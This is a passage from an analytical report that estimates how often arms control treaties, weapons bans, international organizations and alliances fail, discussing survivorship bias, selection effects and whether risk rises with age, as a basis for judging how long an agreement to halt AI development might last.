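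Even the six treaties may have required less restraint than they appear to. According to the Congressional Research Service, Cold War agreements rarely forced either side to significantly change its planned nuclear forces. The Bush administration originally planned to make the cuts in SORT without a treaty, and agreed to one only because Russia insisted. Agreements that required both sides to abandon their plans might fail more often than these did.

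The six treaties are too few to show whether verification makes agreements last. Three of them (INF, START I and New START) allowed on-site inspections and had one withdrawal in 61 agreement-years, while the other three had one in 42. The Jeffreys estimates are 2.5% a year for the inspected treaties and 3.5% for the others, but one more withdrawal from an inspected treaty would reverse the order.

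### The naval treaties between the world wars

The interwar naval treaties were an earlier attempt by great powers to limit the weapons that mattered most to them. The Washington treaty of 1922 capped the battleships and aircraft carriers of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy, and three later agreements extended or supplemented it.

| Treaty | Took effect | Ended | Years | Manner of ending |
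|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Aug 1923 | Dec 1936 | 13.4 | Japan withdrew |
| First London Naval Treaty | Oct 1930 | Dec 1936 | 6.2 | Most of it expired, with a successor that Japan refused to join |
| Anglo-German Naval Agreement | June 1935 | Apr 1939 | 3.9 | Germany renounced it |
| Second London Naval Treaty | July 1937 | Sept 1939 | 2.1 | War broke out |

The naval treaties had two withdrawals in about 26 agreement-years, which gives an estimated failure rate of almost 10% a year, four times the figure for the nuclear treaties. Counting the outbreak of war as a failure raises the estimate to about 14%. Together, the naval and nuclear treaties had four withdrawals in 129 agreement-years, which gives an estimate of 3.5% a year.

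The terms of the naval treaties also made them fragile. Under the Washington treaty, any one power could end the agreement for all of them by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits on battleships lapsed for everyone at the end of 1936.

These failures were not independent, because the approach of the same war caused most of them. States also tend to sign such agreements when the outlook is good. Lippert's thesis divides the years since 1919 into optimistic and pessimistic periods. By his count, which lists each peace treaty separately, 29 of 37 European agreements date from the optimistic periods, which cover only about a third of the years. He classified the periods by his own judgement, but the imbalance is large. An agreement that lasts for decades will probably face worse conditions than those in which it was signed, and a failure rate estimated mainly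 from optimistic periods will be too low for those conditions.

### Multilateral bans

Bans with many members look far more stable. *Annex A. Arms control and disarmament agreements* (2022), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists 126 parties to the 1963 test ban and 112 to the Outer Space Treaty. The average memberships below are rough estimates that allow for growth over time. The count runs to the end of February 2026, and the failure rates are Jeffreys estimates.

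| Treaty | In force since | Average members | Membership-years | Exits | Rate per membership-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | 110 | 6,900 | 0 | 0.007% |
| Outer Space Treaty (no nuclear weapons in orbit) | 1967 | 90 | 5,300 | 0 | 0.009% |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970 | 160 | 9,000 | 1 (North Korea, disputed) | 0.02% |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975 | 140 | 7,100 | 0 | 0.007% |
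| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | 175 | 5,000 | 0 | 0.01% |
| Anti-personnel landmine convention | 1999 | 150 | 4,000 | 5 | 0.14% |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | 2010 | 95 | 1,500 | 1 | 0.10% |
| All seven | | | 38,800 | 7 | 0.02% |

None of the seven treaties has ended. Together they have been in force for about 299 agreement-years, which gives an estimated rate of 0.17% a year at which whole bans end. That is about a fourteenth of the withdrawal rate for the six nuclear treaties. Much of the difference is because these bans can continue after a member leaves.

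Six of the seven exits took effect in the twelve months from March 2025 to February 2026. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster munitions convention. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine convention in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five governments cited the military threat from Russia. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the landmine convention, which has no provision for suspension. If the suspension counted as a sixth exit from that convention, the convention's yearly rate would be 0.16%.

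By the end of 2024, the landmine convention had about 3,900 membership-years and no exits, which gave a Jeffreys estimate of 0.013% a year with an upper 95% bound of 0.05%. Exits since then have raised the estimate about tenfold, well above the old bound. The earlier calculation was correct, but it assumed that the exit rate was steady and that members decided independently whether to leave, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine changed the security of several members at once.

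The average also combines members in very different positions. Eight members of the landmine convention share a land border with Russia: the five that left, plus Belarus, Norway and Ukraine. Together they had about 160 membership-years, so five exits give a rate of around 3% per membership-year. The other members have had no exits in more than 3,800 membership-years. Choosing the group after seeing who left tends to inflate the rate, so 3% is probably too high as a forecast for states in a similar position. Still, the contrast is too large to dismiss, and 3% is close to the rate at which the United States left its nuclear treaties with Moscow.

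Most members of the landmine convention give up almost nothing by staying, because they don't expect to need landmines. The average rate of 0.14% mainly reflects these members. The United States, Russia and China never joined this convention or the one on cluster munitions, so these bans provide no evidence about whether a great power would have stayed.

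## What the record leaves out

The seven multilateral weapons bans in the last section have an estimated failure rate of 0.17% a year because none of them has ended. They are also the bans people still talk about. In 1899, states meeting at The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons and a ban on shells designed only to spread poisonous gas. Both took effect in September 1900. The balloon ban expired in 1905, and several great powers refused to renew it in 1907. The gas ban collapsed in 1915, during the First World War. Adding these two to the seven gives two failures in about 319 agreement-years and an estimated rate of 0.8%, nearly five times as high.

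An agreement enters a dataset only if states propose it, sign it and bring it into force, and someone then records it and keeps it on the list. Cases drop out at every stage, and the effect on the estimated failure rate depends on which ones. When short-lived or failed cases are missing, agreements look more durable than they are, an error called survivorship bias, but some other gaps have the opposite effect.

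### Agreements that never took effect

A list of concluded agreements cannot show how often proposals fail before they bind anyone. An analyst can count these failures using the dataset in Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, which covers all arms control agreements proposed since 1945 and gives dates of signature and entry into force where they exist.

Failed proposals are hard to count because many are revived later. Nelson (2013), in *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control*, compiled just over 40 successful and unsuccessful negotiations and agreements from 1945 to 2010. One of the failures is the 1986 summit in Reykjavik, where American and Soviet negotiators agreed overnight on ceilings of 6,000 long-range warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers for each side. The talks collapsed the next day because Ronald Reagan would not confine research on missile defences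 to the laboratory. But the two countries signed the INF Treaty 14 months later, and START I adopted the same two ceilings in 1991. The long Cold War talks on conventional forces in Europe also failed, but later talks produced a treaty in 1990. An analyst could count these cases as failures or as delays.

Whether they belong in a failure rate depends on the question. The chance that a proposal leads to an agreement that lasts t years is

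p × (1 − h)^t

where p is the chance of getting a regime at all and h is the yearly chance of losing it. Proposals that never take effect belong in p. They do not belong in h, because each would add a failure but no years at risk.

Suppose states propose 100 agreements and 60 take effect. Those 60 stay in force for an average of 20 years, and 24 of them fail, so the yearly failure rate is 24 failures in 1,200 agreement-years, or 2%. At that rate, an agreement in force has a 36% chance of lasting 50 years, and a new proposal has a 22% chance of taking effect and lasting that long. Counting the 40 failed proposals as failures too would raise the apparent yearly rate to 5.3%, and an agreement already in force would seem to have only a 6% chance of lasting 50 years.

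Leaving failed proposals out of h can still cause bias if they differ from the agreements that took effect. Nelson argues that modest agreements are easier to reach but that broad ones, with many confidence-building measures, last longer. If so, some of the agreements that would have lasted longest are never reached, and the observed failure rate is too high. Her main example of durability is the 1990 treaty on conventional forces, which Russia stopped implementing in 2007 and left in 2023.

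Ratification is the next filter. For each agreement in the Uppsala database, Andersson Sundén and colleagues calculated the share of signatories that had not ratified it. The share was 28% for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, 27% for the Outer Space Treaty and 25% for the Arms Trade Treaty. All three are in force, so these figures measure missing members and are little help in estimating how many agreements are missing from the record. The share was not significantly related to the number of verification mechanisms, the presence of dispute procedures, or whether an agreement was bilateral. If anything, it was slightly lower for treaties with more verification. This is some evidence that ratification does not systematically remove demanding agreements, although proposals too demanding for anyone to sign would not appear in the data.

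The team suspects that domestic politics matters more, based on earlier research and individual cases. For example, the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. The treaty needs ratification by 44 named states and has still not taken effect, 30 years after it opened for signature. Yet no state that signed it has openly carried out a nuclear test explosion since signing. A dataset that counts years only from entry into force misses this period of restraint, which makes the estimated failure rate too high.

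Leaving out other treaties that never took effect biases the rate downwards. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II in 1979, and the United States dropped its limits in 1986, shortly after the treaty's intended term had run out. START II was signed in 1993, and Russia declared in 2002 that it was no longer bound by it. If the clock starts at signature, the record of American and Soviet or Russian missile treaties grows from six treaties and 104 agreement-years to eight treaties and about 127 agreement-years. Counting the two abandoned treaties as failures along with the two withdrawals raises the estimate from 2.4% to 3.5% a year.

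Some agreements are never submitted for ratification. The Uppsala database lists the 2015 Iran nuclear deal as unratified because its negotiators made it a political agreement to keep it away from the Senate. The United States withdrew less than three years later. One case proves little, but if ratification screens out agreements with weak domestic support, failure rates estimated from ratified treaties will be too low for agreements that skip it. Such agreements may be common, since Nyarko notes that the Senate approved only 19 treaties during the Obama administration.

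### Registers of survivors and unwritten deals

A register that lists only agreements in force contains no failures. If one edition lists 100 agreements that are 20 years old on average, an analyst might count 2,000 agreement-years without a failure and estimate a rate of 0.025% a year. The estimate would be the same even if another 100 agreements had ended the year before. *Treaties in Force*, the State Department list that Nyarko used, is such a register. He found which agreements had ended by comparing yearly editions, but this method misses any agreement that begins and ends between two editions.

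Other forms of restraint do not appear in any register. The Congressional Research Service notes that arms control has produced informal arrangements as well as treaties, and that the George W. Bush administration usually preferred unilateral or ad hoc measures. The small number of new treaties in those years therefore does not prove that states stopped restraining themselves.

Leaving out informal deals could bias the estimate in either direction. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in late 1958 without a treaty, and the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, so omitting that moratorium removes a failure after less than three years. In 1962 John F. Kennedy privately assured the Soviet Union that American missiles would leave Turkey. The United States kept the promise, but the public did not learn of it for years. Secret deals that failed quietly may never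 come to light.

Researchers can recover some informal deals. Kimball's *Examining informal defence and security arrangements' legalization* draws on non-treaty sources to list such arrangements between the United States and Canada from 1955 to 2005. But close allies are the easiest case, because rivals have more reason to conceal what they have promised each other.

### Agreements that were already old

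Even a complete list of agreements can mislead if it starts too late. Suppose 100 agreements each face a 10% chance of failure in each of their first ten years and a 1% chance in every year after that. About 65 fail in the first ten years. A dataset that starts then contains only the other 35, of which three or four fail over the next ten years.

| What the analyst counts | Failures | Agreement-years | Yearly rate |
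|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 agreements, years 1–10 | 65 | 651 | 10% |
| The 35 survivors, years 11–20 | 3.3 | 333 | 1% |
| The full 20 years | 68 | 985 | 7% |
| The 35 survivors, counted from signing | 3.3 | 682 | 0.5% |

The last row is the serious mistake, because it halves a rate that is already low. The correction is the rule for delayed entry from the first section, which counts exposure only from the date of observation:

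yearly rate = failures / sum of (age when observation ends − age when observation begins)

This estimate of 1% is correct for older agreements but doesn't cover an agreement's first ten years. In this example, a new agreement has a 32% chance of lasting 20 years, but applying the 1% rate would give 82%.

To estimate the early hazard, the dataset must also include agreements that someone has watched from the start. If states signed 50 new ones in the year it opened, about 33 would fail within ten years, and the analyst could estimate 10% from the young agreements and 1% from the old. Pooling them would give 5.4%, which describes neither group. A Kaplan–Meier curve can handle such a mixture if the analyst counts each agreement as at risk only at the ages when it was under observation. (A real record with this pattern could also reflect hidden differences between agreements, which a later section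 takes up.)

The correction is small for the best-known arms control treaties. According to the data vendor Baselight, the United Nations has published the status of multilateral disarmament agreements since 1978. If observation of the seven bans began then, four of them would lose a total of 35 years of exposure, and the estimated failure rate would rise from 0.17% to 0.19%. But this assumes that someone listed the bans in 1978 and followed them forwards. If an analyst picks bans today because they are still in force, observation begins today and the exposure is zero, however old the bans are.

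### States choose what to join

The filters described so far remove agreements from the record. States also decide what an agreement will require and whether to join it, and both choices affect how often the recorded agreements fail.

In the early 1990s several scholars argued that states usually comply with treaties, that enforcement has little to do with it, and that most violations come from unclear rules or a lack of capacity. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that states mostly sign treaties that are easy to keep. They compared judging treaties by compliance to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes, since an orchestra that rehearses less can make as few mistakes as before by choosing easier music.

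The record leaves out depth, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In one model of a tariff agreement, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits as the agreement deepens. Two periods of retaliation are enough to protect a 5% tariff cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37%. If states can't arrange enough punishment to enforce a deep treaty, they settle for a shallow one and comply with it.

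The arms control record partly fits. SALT I froze the number of land-based missile launchers at about the existing level, and SALT II would have let each side increase its nuclear weapons by 50% to 70%. The later INF and START treaties required real cuts, but Downs and colleagues question how deep the cuts were, because the Soviet system that would otherwise have built the weapons was disappearing. The Washington Naval Treaty was the most ambitious agreement they discuss, and it had the most compliance problems. One Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%, and two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000.

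If most of the record comes from shallow agreements, the average failure rate is too low for a deep one. Suppose 800 of 1,000 agreement-years come from shallow agreements with a yearly failure rate of 0.5%, and 200 come from deep ones with a rate of 5%. The record then has four shallow failures and ten deep ones, for an average of 1.4% a year. An agreement with that average rate has a 49% chance of lasting 50 years, but a deep one has an 8% chance. A halt on AI development would be deep by this definition. Strong enforcement might lower its failure rate, but the record has too few agreements that were both deep and strongly enforced to show by how much.

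Treaties may restrain their members, or they may merely attract states that would have behaved well anyway. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, examined Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. States that accept it promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions. In yearly data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, signatories restricted payments 26% of the time, compared with 76% for non-signatories. But the IMF encourages countries to sign once they have removed their restrictions, and the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before they signed.

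The political scientist Beth Simmons had earlier adjusted for measurable differences between countries and found that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely. Von Stein also corrected statistically for unmeasured differences, such as a government's commitment to open markets. The effect shrank to 13 points in the first year after a country lifted its restrictions and almost vanished after that. By this account, selection explains between 31% and 95% of the effect that a standard model finds.

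Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that governments that expect to comply are more likely to sign, and that signing also makes them try harder to comply when it becomes costly. They also argued that von Stein's estimator is unreliable and that most of the drop in the estimated effect came from other changes to the model, such as how it handled time. When they removed the correction for selection and changed nothing else, the estimated effect in the first two years rose by only about four percentage points. They then paired new signatories with similar countries that had not signed, and found that signing reduced the chance of restrictions in the following year by 24 points. The 95% interval runs from 4 to 43 points, which includes von Stein's estimate of 13.

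The objection to von Stein's method seems sound, but pairing countries adjusts only for differences that researchers can measure. Simmons later called the available methods "highly imperfect". The dispute matters less for estimating a failure rate, because both sides accept that signatories were unusually willing to comply. Even 27 points is only about half of the raw 50-point gap between signatories and other countries, though the two figures are not strictly comparable. The signatories' failure rate therefore underestimates the rate for a state that joins reluctantly.

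Screening would also protect an AI agreement less. The IMF could wait until a country was ready, but a halt led by the United States and China needs both countries, whether or not they are ready. And if von Stein is right that a commitment has little force once the conditions behind it change, a low failure rate in the early years would be weak evidence about the decades that follow.

Selection can also make members look worse. Hencken Ritter (2011) notes that states bound by human rights treaties have sometimes violated them more than one would otherwise expect. If governments with bad records join to improve their image, the violation rate among all members will be higher than the rate among states that join sincerely. The Soviet Union's membership of the Biological Weapons Convention suggests that this can happen in arms control too.

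### Collapses are easier to remember

When an agreement works, there is often nothing to report. A December 2018 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described the pros and cons of leaving the INF Treaty as "thoroughly debated". The two treaties limiting underground nuclear explosions, by contrast, have stayed in force since 1990 with little public attention. *Information and International Agreements* (Raustiala, 2010) observes that information about how agreements perform is often lacking, so even a careful researcher may find little evidence of quiet compliance.

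Remembering failed agreements more readily than surviving ones raises the estimated failure rate. Suppose 30 of 100 agreements have failed and each has 20 years of exposure, for a true rate of 1.5% a year. An analyst working from memory recalls 27 of the failures but only 28 of the 70 agreements that still stand. The estimate is then 27 failures in 1,100 agreement-years, or about 2.5% a year. The recall figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for treaties.

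The Hague bans show the same problem. The 1899 conference also banned bullets that expand inside the body, and that ban is still in force after more than 125 years. Adding only the two failed Hague bans to the seven modern ones gives an estimated failure rate of 0.8% a year, while adding all three gives 0.6%. The remedy is to choose cases by a rule, such as every weapons ban from a given conference, before looking at how they ended.

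Memory bias can partly cancel survivorship bias, but there is no reason to expect the two to be the same size. Accounts of violations also overrepresent demanding treaties. In the example of shallow and deep agreements, the deep ones supply 20% of the exposure but 71% of the failures, so case studies of failure will mostly describe them. By contrast, undetected violations, covered earlier, lower the estimated rate.

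### Which gaps existing data can fill

Proposals and unratified treaties are the easiest gaps to fill. Besides Kreps's dataset, Peake's *Treaties 1949 to 2020 (N=1000) Treaty Gridlock Analysis* provides data on 1,000 treaties that American presidents sent to the Senate. The Alva Myrdal Centre says its database project covers negotiations as well as agreements.

| What is missing | Effect on the estimated failure rate | Can existing data correct it? |
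|---|---|---|
| Proposals that never took effect | None directly, but the chance of getting a regime looks too high | Largely, for arms control since 1945 |
| Treaties signed but never in force | Too low if restraint collapsed, too high if it held | Yes, by starting the clock at signature for every treaty |
| Agreements that a register has dropped | Too low | Yes, if older editions survive |
| Informal and secret deals | Unknown | Partly for informal deals, hardly at all for secret ones |
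| The early years of old agreements | Too low for a new agreement, if risk is highest early on | Only if the data include other agreements observed from the start |
| Deep agreements that states avoided | Too low for a deep agreement | No, although analysts can compare the few deep ones that exist |
| Reluctant states that did not join | Usually too low for a reluctant state | Only in part, and the methods are in dispute |
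| Quiet successes | Too high | Yes, by choosing cases with a fixed rule |

An analyst who lacks the data to correct a bias can still calculate how much it would matter. For example, if reluctant states would make a demanding agreement twice as likely to fail each year as the record suggests, an estimate of 2% a year should be 4%, which cuts the chance of the agreement lasting 50 years from 36% to 13%.

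## Whether the risk of failure rises or falls with age

Most of the rates so far are the same for an agreement's second year and its fortieth. If the risk changes with age, a rate averaged over agreements of all ages could be badly wrong for a new one. Statisticians use the term "duration dependence" when a hazard rate rises or falls with a case's age.

The Weibull distribution is the simplest common model that allows for it. The hazard at age t is

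h(t) = (θ/τ) × (t/τ)^(θ − 1)

where τ sets the timescale and θ is the shape parameter. The hazard is constant if θ is 1, falls with age if θ is below 1, and rises if θ is above 1. Each agreement in the table has a 50% chance of lasting 20 years.

| Shape θ | Hazard at age 1 | At age 20 | At age 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (falling) | 7.7% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 1 (constant) | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 2 (rising) | 0.3% | 6.9% | 17% |

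In all three Weibull cases, half of all agreements fail within 20 years, but the chance of lasting 50 years ranges from 33% when the risk falls with age to about 1% when it rises. An analyst who knew only the 20-year figure could not tell the cases apart. A Weibull hazard can only rise, only fall or stay constant, so the model cannot describe a risk that rises and then falls, or one that jumps in particular years.

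### Reasons for a changing risk

There are several reasons to think that agreements become less likely to fail as they age. The political scientist Robert Keohane argued in 1984 that international institutions are easier to maintain than to build, so states will keep a mediocre one rather than negotiate another. Governments also adapt their laws and routines to an agreement, which makes it harder to abandon. Other scholars emphasize habit, since officials who have followed a rule for decades may stop thinking of it as a choice. If the agreement has a secretariat, its staff will look for new tasks when the old ones run out.

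The hazard can also fall with age because states that never liked an agreement tend to leave early, and agreements with weak support tend to collapse early. The remaining states are less likely to leave on average, and the remaining agreements are less likely to collapse, even if nothing about them has changed.

The main argument for a rising hazard is that the text of an agreement stays fixed while circumstances change. In Leeds and Savun's study, alliances were more likely to end in violation after a shift in power, and a large shift becomes more likely as time passes. New technology can also undermine an agreement. The 1922 naval treaty limited battleships, but aircraft and submarines made battleships less important. This problem might be worse for a halt on AI development. If the halt relied on controlling large stocks of advanced chips, it would become harder to police as chips became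 cheaper and training methods more efficient.

Exit clauses can concentrate the risk in particular years. Helfer found that some treaties forbid withdrawal for a fixed number of years, some allow it only at set intervals, and some allow it only once. The conventions of the International Labour Organization typically open a one-year window for withdrawal every ten years. The Washington Naval Treaty could not end before 31 December 1936, so an analyst in 1933 would have counted ten years without a withdrawal when none could have taken effect.

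Renewal dates have the same effect. New START had a ten-year term, and Washington and Moscow extended it in February 2021, two days before it expired. Suppose an agreement has a 1% chance of failing in an ordinary year and a 20% chance of not being renewed at the end of each decade. Its chance of lasting ten years and being renewed is 0.99^10 × 0.8, or 72%, which is equivalent to a constant failure rate of 3.2% a year. An estimate based on only the first nine years would be about 1% a year, roughly a third of that.

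### Treaties by age

One of Helfer's comparisons seems to show that treaties become more likely to lose members as they age. By the end of 2004, 37 of the 265 multilateral treaties concluded between 1945 and 1949 (14%) had lost at least one member, compared with 154 of the 5,151 concluded from 1950 onwards (3%). Helfer suggests that states may be abandoning outdated treaties, and that treaties may have an average "shelf life".

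However, the older treaties have also had longer to lose a member. They had been open to exits for about 57 years, and a constant hazard of 0.26% a year would produce 14% over that period. If states concluded the later treaties at an even pace, those treaties were about 27 years old on average, and 3% over 27 years is about 0.11% a year. Allowing for time at risk therefore shrinks the gap from nearly fivefold to a little over twofold.

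Ageing alone is unlikely to explain the rest. For it to do so, the Weibull shape parameter would have to be about 3.3, making a 50-year-old treaty about 40 times as likely as a ten-year-old one to lose its first member in a given year. Helfer also found that exits, as a percentage of all ratifications to date, stayed roughly constant or fell slightly over half a century in which the average ratification was getting older. This is evidence against such a steep rise in risk.

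The treaties of the late 1940s may have differed from later ones in ways other than age. For example, they may have had more members, and so more chances to lose one. Helfer's figures show all the treaties at a single date, in 2004, when every 57-year-old treaty dated from 1947. They therefore cannot be used to separate the effect of a treaty's age from the effect of when it was made.

### Organizations, alliances and ceasefires

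International organizations seem to become safer with age, at least after their first few decades. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that the share of organizations surviving falls fairly quickly over the first 30 years, then more slowly, and levels off at around year 50. Of the 218 dead organizations in her data, states replaced 61 with successors, dissolved 58, let 48 fall inactive and merged 40 into other bodies, while only four expired.

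Her counts give rough death rates for the early years. Forty-seven organizations died in their first decade and about 64 in their second. All 561 organizations in the data were founded at least ten years before the data end, so the death rate in the first decade was about 0.9% a year. In the second decade it was at least 1.3%, and probably higher, because some organizations had not yet reached the age of 20. The risk therefore seems to rise before it falls, which no Weibull curve can fit. Part of the rise may come from the coding, which counts an organization as dead from inactivity only after ten years without activity.

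Whether age itself protects an organization is less clear. Only a few are very old, and the oldest differ from the rest in other ways. Many are technical bodies with worldwide membership, such as the International Telecommunication Union (1865) and the Universal Postal Union (1874). European regional organizations were about seven times as likely to die as global ones. Of the 47 organizations that existed on the eve of the First World War, 31 were still working after 1929. These survivors had twice as many members on average as the others but were not noticeably older. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that size and geographical reach, rather than age, may explain why older organizations last longer.

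The risk of failure can also depend on the calendar year. *What Kills International Organizations?* emphasizes outside shocks. A shock such as a world war hits organizations of every age at once. If many organizations in a dataset were 20 years old in 1939, the data will show a peak in risk at about that age even if age didn't cause the failures.

Evidence from alliances suggests that the risk of failure rises with age. D. Scott Bennett's *Testing alternative models of alliance duration, 1816-1984* (1997) applied a hazard model to 207 alliances, partly to test whether they strengthen as they become institutionalized. It found that alliances appeared more likely to dissolve the longer they lasted. The model accounted for changes in threats, national power and type of government, so the rise is in addition to any effect of those changes. But if many of the endings were scheduled, as some were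 in Leeds and Savun's data, the result would be weak evidence about broken commitments. Such estimates also depend on the statistical technique, and in 1999 Bennett published a second article on measuring duration dependence when conditions vary over time.

The six American and Soviet or Russian missile treaties fit the alliance pattern. They had no withdrawals in about 93 agreement-years before the age of 25, and two in the 11 agreement-years after that age. If the hazard had been constant, the chance of both withdrawals falling in those 11 years would have been about 1%. This figure overstates the evidence for a rising hazard, because the cut-off at 25 was chosen after looking at the data and the same country made both withdrawals. But obsolescence is a plausible explanation. The ABM Treaty stayed in force for a decade after the Soviet Union dissolved, and by 2019 American officials were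 complaining that the INF Treaty did not bind China.

Some ceasefires fall apart within days or months, while others hold for years (Fortna 2003, *Scraps of Paper?*). A record with so many early collapses would produce a falling hazard. This may be because peace grows stronger as former enemies get used to it, or because some ceasefires were weak from the start. Fortna's results give some support to the second explanation. She found that peace lasted longer after agreements with measures such as demilitarized zones, peacekeepers and joint commissions, even after allowing for how decisively the war had ended, its toll and the balance of power.

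There is less evidence on duration dependence than the number of studies suggests. Most of the studies in earlier sections used Cox models, which do not require an assumption about how the baseline hazard changes over time, so researchers often have no reason to report whether the risk rises or falls.

### When a falling hazard is an illusion

Suppose there are 100 restraint regimes. Fifty are weak, with a 10% chance of failing each year, and 50 are strong, with a 1% chance. These chances don't change as the regimes age. An analyst who cannot tell the two kinds apart sees only the last column of the table.

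| Year | Weak regimes left | Strong regimes left | Hazard for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 5.5% |
| 10 | 19 | 46 | 3.7% |
| 20 | 7 | 41 | 2.3% |
| 40 | 1 | 34 | 1.2% |

The group's hazard falls by more than half in 20 years because the weak regimes fail first. A Weibull curve fitted to the shares that survive 5 and 20 years would have a shape parameter of about 0.77, which would look like clear evidence that each regime becomes less likely to fail as it ages.

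The falling curve is still the right forecast for a new agreement if nobody can tell which kind of regime it is. After 20 years, the chance that a surviving regime is one of the strong ones has risen from 50% to 87%, so confidence in it should rise too. But it would be a mistake to conclude that age itself made the regime safer. A government might prop up a weak agreement for 20 years with money and concessions, expecting it to become safe, and find that it still had a 10% chance of failing each year once the support stopped. The falling curve is the wrong forecast if there is already good reason to think that an agreement is weak.

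The record often mixes cases with different risks of failure. *The Death of Major International Organizations* finds that major organizations dissolve at considerably lower rates than minor ones, with only 21 deaths of major organizations since 1815. All the exits from the landmine convention came from members that border Russia. Pooling such cases should produce a risk of failure that falls with age, even if age itself has no effect.

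A mixture of regimes with different constant hazards can produce a falling hazard for the group, but never a rising one. The rising hazard Bennett found is therefore harder to dismiss as an effect of hidden differences between regimes, which would have pulled his estimate the other way. Other errors can still produce a false rise. For example, ignoring delayed entry makes young agreements look too safe.

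### Frailty and cure models

Statisticians have two main ways of allowing for hidden differences. The first is the frailty model, which the opening section described for groups of related agreements. It can also give every agreement its own multiplier:

h(t) for agreement i = vᵢ × h₀(t)

The multiplier v is 1 on average, and the analyst estimates how much it varies. If the estimated variation is large, the analyst attributes more of the fall in the hazard to sorting and less to age.

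The answer depends on an assumption about how the multipliers are distributed. Many analysts choose a gamma distribution, because it gives a simple formula for the group's hazard when each agreement's own hazard is constant:

group hazard after t years = h / (1 + σ²ht)

where h is the average hazard at the start and σ² is the variance of the multipliers. In the two-group example, h is 5.5% and σ² is 0.67, so the formula gives 3.2% after 20 years. The true figure is about 2.2%. The gamma model has the right average and the right variance, but it spreads the regimes along a continuous range when they really come in two kinds. A dataset with ten or 20 failures could not show which description was correct.

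A larger sample would not fully solve the problem. Any Weibull curve with a shape parameter below 1 can be reproduced exactly by a mixture of agreements that each have a constant hazard. An analyst who knows only the ages at failure therefore cannot tell whether individual agreements become safer with age or the weak ones simply fail first. The analyst also needs other information, such as measured differences between the agreements or several agreements with the same parties. Both are scarce for restraint between great powers.

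The second remedy is the cure model, which comes from medicine. Williford (2021), in *Using the Proportional Hazards Cure Model*, points out that standard survival models assume that every case will eventually fail. The assumption is often wrong in international relations, where many countries that have had one civil war will never have another. A cure model estimates two things together, the share of cases that will never fail and the failure rate among the rest:

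S(t) = π + (1 − π) × S₁(t)

Here π is the immune share and S₁(t) is the survival curve of the cases that can fail. The model can also help distinguish features that make failure impossible from those that only delay it. Inspections that made some agreements permanent would raise π, while inspections that only delayed failure would lower the hazard of the agreements at risk. Williford re-analysed a study of recurring civil conflict and reached different conclusions with the standard model and the cure model.

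Estimating π requires a survival curve that drops and then stays flat for a long time, with enough old cases to show that the flat part is real. The arms control record is too short for that. The six missile treaties have all ended and none of the seven multilateral bans has. Pooling them might lead an analyst to conclude that about half of arms control treaties are immune (7 of 13), when the data contain two different kinds of treaty. Probably no agreement between governments is immune anyway, since its parties can always change their minds. A hazard of 0.1% a year would look the same as zero for several decades.

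### Forecasts from age alone

Two popular arguments skip the record of other agreements and forecast from an agreement's age. The Lindy effect, which takes its name from a New York delicatessen where comedians discussed how long careers in show business would last, is the idea that the older an idea or institution is, the longer it can expect to last. In its usual mathematical form, the hazard is inversely proportional to age:

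h(t) = α / t

If α is 2, something that has lasted 50 years will last another 50 on average. But its hazard at age 50 is still 4% a year, and its chance of lasting another 50 years is only 25%. A few extremely long lives pull up the average. The value of α also has to come from data on comparable cases, so age alone is not enough to estimate how much longer something will last.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule in 1993 that seems to avoid this. He assumed that an observer comes across a thing at a random moment in its life. There is then a 50% chance that the moment falls in the middle half, in which case the thing will last between a third of its present age and three times its present age. Gott had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and the rule gave a 50% chance that it would last between about three and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later.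 In general, the chance that something of age a will last at least x more years is

a / (a + x)

Under this rule, a 50-year-old agreement has an even chance of lasting another 50 years and about a 2% chance of failing in the next year, compared with about 9% for a ten-year-old agreement. The same formula follows from assuming a constant but unknown hazard with a flat prior. Under that assumption, the estimated risk falls with age only because longer survival is evidence that the hazard is probably low, so the drop doesn't show that agreements strengthen with age.

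The organizations that existed in 1914 provide a rough test. Eleven of the 24 founded before 1900 were still operating in 2015, compared with only three of the about 24 founded between 1900 and 1914. If the first group averaged 30 years old in 1914 and the second group seven, Gott's rule would have given them about a 23% and a 6% chance of lasting another 101 years. The actual shares were 46% and 13%. The rule correctly predicted that the older group would do better, but it underestimated survival in both groups. The older group also included many of the technical bodies that would have been likely to last at any age.

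Both arguments fail when better information is available. In February 2025, New START was 14 years old, and Gott's rule gave it a 93% chance of lasting more than another year. But the treaty allowed only one extension, which the parties had already used, so it was due to expire within twelve months. The Lindy effect also fails if the risk rises with age, as it may have done for the ABM and INF treaties. They were the oldest of the six missile treaties when the United States withdrew from them, so by the Lindy effect they should have been the safest.

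Gott's rule also requires that the moment of observation be random. A wedding guest should not use it to forecast the marriage, because the guest is there because the marriage is beginning. The same problem applies to assessing an AI agreement when states sign it. One year after signing, the rule would give the agreement only a 2% chance of lasting another 50 years. It would give a one-year-old treaty on postage the same chance, because the estimate depends only on age.

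## Choosing past cases to compare with an AI agreement

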